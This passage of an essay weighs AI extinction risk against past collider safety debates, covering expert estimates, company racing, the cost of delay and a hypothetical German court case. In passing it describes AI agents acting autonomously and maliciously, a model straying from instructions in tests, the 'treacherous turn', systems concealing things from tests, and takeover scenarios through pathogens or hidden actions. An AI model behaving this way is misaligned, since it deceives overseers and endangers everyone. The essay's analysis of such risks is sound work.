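The obvious objection, given in the last column, is that the figure for RHIC is only an upper limit, while the figure for AI is one informed person's opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has estimated the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The highest guess in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which reports the remark, is 99.99 per cent, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

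People also mean different things by doom. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that most people survive. Hubinger explicitly meant extinction, but Amodei's 25 per cent may include outcomes that people survive, so it can't simply be multiplied by the world's population to estimate deaths. Axios suggests that people in AI laboratories may use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

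So we should not take the ratio of seven million literally. But the objection does not help AI developers much, because the contrast is sharper when we compare like with like. Most physicists estimate that the risk from RHIC is zero or indistinguishable from zero. The risk from RHIC also has an upper limit, whereas nobody has evidence that could cap the probability for AI at 10 per cent, let alone at two in a hundred million.

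Distrusting Hinton and Hubinger doesn't help either. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that a figure like 10 per cent is about right, and a 99 per cent chance that there is no danger. The overall risk is then 0.1 per cent, or eight million expected deaths. Reaching Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths would mean putting the risk at about one in 67 million, which is remarkably confident for a technology that its inventors don't fully understand.

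In May 2025, Max Tegmark, who worked out the limit on cosmic disasters with Bostrom, called on the companies building superintelligence to calculate the probability that humans will lose control of it (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, and hoped that a value agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

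Publishing a calculation would at least let outsiders attack its assumptions, as Kent attacked Brookhaven's. The precedent is weaker than the name suggests, though, because Compton's probability probably never came from a calculation. The Los Alamos physicists instead calculated a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they could do because they knew a good deal about nitrogen nuclei and electrons. AI companies have no comparable equations, so a percentage from them could easily be a gut feeling like Hinton's, stated more precisely. They might do better to estimate a margin, as Los Alamos did, such as how much more capable a model would have to become before it could defeat their safeguards.

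### Leben's threshold

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben compared the danger of a black hole at the LHC with the danger of AI. Blaise Pascal had argued that any chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite reward, and Leben applied this argument to infinite losses. To avoid worrying about every imaginable disaster, he counted only those that are plausible enough. He thought AI met this standard, though a black hole at the LHC may not. If extinction is an infinite loss, no finite benefit could justify building advanced AI.

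Leben also found it plausible that humanity might go extinct for lack of an AI that could have saved it. The two infinite losses then cancel, leaving only the ordinary benefits, so he concluded that we should build the AI.

The threshold is a sensible idea, and the German judges used something like it, but Leben never said where it lies. He also got one fact about the LHC wrong. He wrote that no physicist had declared a catastrophe utterly impossible, but CERN's assessors had come very close to doing so.

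His cancellation is harder to accept. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, not zero, and two finite risks cancel only if they are equal. Waiting ten years for safer AI would lead to our extinction only if another disaster struck in those ten years and AI would have stopped it. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by William Broad and Metz, reports Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from pandemics in a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3 per cent in ten years. Even if AI would have prevented every such pandemic, 0.3 per cent does not cancel 10 per cent. AI might also help someone start a pandemic.

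### No cosmic rays for AI

Physicists never had to rely only on theory, because cosmic rays had been causing collisions like the LHC's for billions of years. This record is the best evidence for the collider's safety, and AI has nothing like it. AI Impacts observes that no human has ever interacted with an intelligence more capable than all humans. This is the largest gap in the comparison, and it weakens any reassurance the LHC might offer about AI.

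For AI, the closest thing to a natural record is what humans have done to other animals. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that we have wiped out many less intelligent species without trying to. This is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because natural selection gave us appetites and rivalries that a machine need not have. Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* calls the analogy between natural and artificial intelligence false for roughly this reason.

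The theory is also far less settled for AI than it was for the collider, though collider physics had gaps too. In 2008, the Russian physicist Grigory Vilkovisky announced a proof that Hawking radiation would carry off only about half of a black hole's mass. Rothman wrote that if this were correct, black holes from CERN might survive "long enough to be taken seriously". He meant taken seriously as objects of science, but readers took it as a warning. But as Ord and colleagues acknowledged, Giddings and Mangano had backup arguments in case the theory of black-hole decay failed. AI researchers don't have even one agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

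Nobody can prove that advanced AI is safe or that it is dangerous, so which side benefits depends on who has to prove what. The lack of theory favours the companies if critics must demonstrate the danger, as in the American courts, but leaves developers with almost no chance of making their case if they must demonstrate safety, as *Affirmative safety* recommends.

### One collider, many companies

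The LHC was a single machine in a single tunnel. If the CERN Council had closed it, nobody else could have built another for many years. An AI company that stops may only hand the lead to a competitor, and a LessWrong commenter on the same post gives this as the usual reason why individual companies don't stop. It is a fair argument against expecting one company to act alone. But it also makes the total danger larger, because each competitor takes its own risks. Suppose five companies each kept to Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent. The chance that at least one of them caused the disaster would be

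1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6 per cent,

if the risks were independent. A limit on risk to the whole world therefore has to cover all the companies together, which only governments can arrange.

Governments owned CERN, and it had no shares to sell. When Hubinger gave his estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Private ownership is a reason to want more outside control of AI companies than CERN had. The companies are also easier to regulate because they lack CERN's treaty immunity.

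The commercial motive also makes the experts' testimony harder to judge. CERN's physicists had an interest in saying that their machine was safe, but critics of the AI industry think it gains from saying that its systems are dangerous. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the companies have set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of men so clever that only they can understand what they are making. He is right that building a system does not make someone an authority on what it will do to society. But self-interest explains less well the warnings of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, or Coxon, who resigned.

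The two cases also differ in how often someone has to decide. Governments approved the LHC once and then mostly left it alone, whereas AI companies decide again with every new generation of models. The LessWrong post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a prize. A standard that looks tolerable for one experiment can be far too loose for a series, because the chance of surviving *n* decisions that each carry a risk *p* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 10 per cent risk each time, that chance falls below half after seven decisions. At Dar and colleagues' limit for RHIC, it would take about 35 million.

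One of the post's readers replied that developers hope a successful superintelligence would make the world permanently safer, so nobody would have to gamble again. If true, that would justify a larger single risk. But it also gives every company the same excuse for going ahead, and the series of gambles ends only if the company that succeeds is right about what it has built. A clear advantage of repeated decisions is that people can change their minds between them.

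### What a delay would cost

The comparison favours AI most on benefits. Postponing the LHC for ten years would have delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson until 2022, while postponing AI might delay treatments for people who are ill now. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, takes the danger fairly seriously but opposes shutting AI down. He writes that people care a great deal about the likely benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

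A larger benefit justifies a larger risk, but only within limits, as an invented example shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths. Each year of delay would then result in six million more deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.075 per cent chance of human extinction. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. If it left the risk unchanged, the only effect would be the additional deaths. So for anyone who believes the 10 per cent figure, the case for delay mainly depends on whether researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer and whether everybody would wait.

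Scientists have paused research they feared was dangerous before. AI Impacts describes how in 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. Biologists kept to it even though many disagreed. A conference at Asilomar the next year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which regulators later relaxed. Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data. That was a false alarm too, and the pause did fairly little harm to biology. It was easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be, because the scientists depended on public grants and had no trillion-dollar companies to protect.

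### Small failures

A collider disaster would come with hardly any warning. If one dangerous strangelet were enough to consume the Earth, there would be no smaller accident to learn from first. AI gives much more warning, because weaker models misbehave in ways that people survive, and developers can study what went wrong. *Skeptic* relies on this when it argues that AI improves step by step, so any turn for the worse will come with "road signs" and enough time to correct course.

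Some of the signs have appeared. Axios mentions recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it strayed from its instructions in tests. But learning from small failures works only if weak systems fail in the same way as strong ones. Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn" describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak and stops doing so once it is powerful enough. And if AI comes to do most of the work on improving AI, the improvements may arrive faster than anyone can study them.

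Somebody also has to act on the warning. Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened its rubber seals. Engineers had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier, and the night before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. According to Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry, NASA's management aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate at about one in 100.

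### The German tests

Suppose someone in Germany complained to the constitutional court about AI, as Schröter did about the LHC. The judges in her case wanted current scientific knowledge to practically rule out a harm of apocalyptic size. The best argument that AI fails this test is that several of the people building it put the chance of such a disaster at 10 per cent or more. The best reply is that they mean future systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. The complainant would therefore do better to challenge the training of much more powerful models than the sale of existing ones.

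She would next need an intelligible account of how the disaster could happen. Her best witness might be Vermeer, even though he set out to show that AI could not exterminate us. His team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that an AI might cause extinction with engineered pathogens or by secretly producing a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. The AI would have to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems it needed, persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and be able to continue without them. The government could quote his finding that each scenario would be immensely challenging and that none could happen by accident. But the court asked only for a coherent account, even if the disaster was unlikely, and Vermeer's is far more coherent than Schröter's "atto-quasar".

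The next question is whether scientists are discussing the possibility, or whether experts cannot completely exclude it. Broad and Metz make the best case for answering no. They report that many top researchers consider the fears wildly overblown. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told them, "We are very far away." Other critics said that the belief in extinction took hold before the technology showed its power, and that believers now interpret every event to fit an old story. A government lawyer could add that a wild guess is not science, even when an eminent person makes it.

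Still, the condition is probably met. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take extinction seriously, while LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". UnHerd argues that uncertainty is the appropriate response when eminent experts disagree about their own subject. The judges in Karlsruhe did not require agreement, and Schröter's difficulty was that almost the whole profession was against her. In the survey that AI Impacts cites, at least half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance at about 5 per cent or more. Those who answered may have been more worried than those who didn't, but a few isolated warnings would not produce that median. Vermeer's team also wanted to rule out extinction and could not.

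Disagreement alone would not win the case, because the judges also required professional argument that addresses attempts at refutation. The complainant could not just cite a percentage. She would have to answer Steven Pinker, for example, who finds it contradictory that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. She could reply that companies competing for customers could hand over control gradually, giving their systems a little more independence each year, and that tests might not detect that a system was concealing something. This reply may not persuade, but it is the kind of argument the court wanted.

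A complainant who brought a similar case about AI would have little trouble with the rule against contradicting accepted knowledge, since the field has so little accepted theory. That lack could also weaken her case, because the court in the collider case spoke of reasonable doubt based on established scientific premises, and the government could ask her what those premises are.

Her weakest point would be the requirement that others can test the chain of causes independently. They can test the early links, and Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. But nobody can test whether a superintelligence would overpower us without building one, and the roboticist Alan Winfield objects that the doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of events. However, the judges meant this requirement to exclude made-up disasters. Alan Turing already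 expected in 1951 that machines would take control, so the idea was not invented to stop OpenAI. Critics count the age of the belief against it as science, but here its age would help her case.

### Who would have to act

If the warning passed the court's test, the German state would have the duty to protect life, but the complaint would most likely fail at this point. In the LHC case, Germany helped to pay for the machine and had a vote on CERN's Council, so the judges could at least describe what withdrawing would mean. Germany has no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. It could stop buying their products, refuse subsidies to German developers, and press for stricter European rules or a treaty, but none of this would prevent an American company from training a model in America.

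The court would also let the government choose its measures, as long as they were not wholly unsuitable. Germany could cite the AI Act and the European Commission's new powers to restrict a model. The complainant could reply that withdrawing a product from the European market is wholly unsuitable against a danger that might begin inside a laboratory in California. Her objection would be reasonable, but judges who trusted the government's assessment of black holes would be unlikely to order it to change its foreign policy.

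The United States could do far more, because it has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies. But its constitution imposes no equivalent duty. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the guarantee of due process does not generally oblige the government to protect people from harm by private parties.
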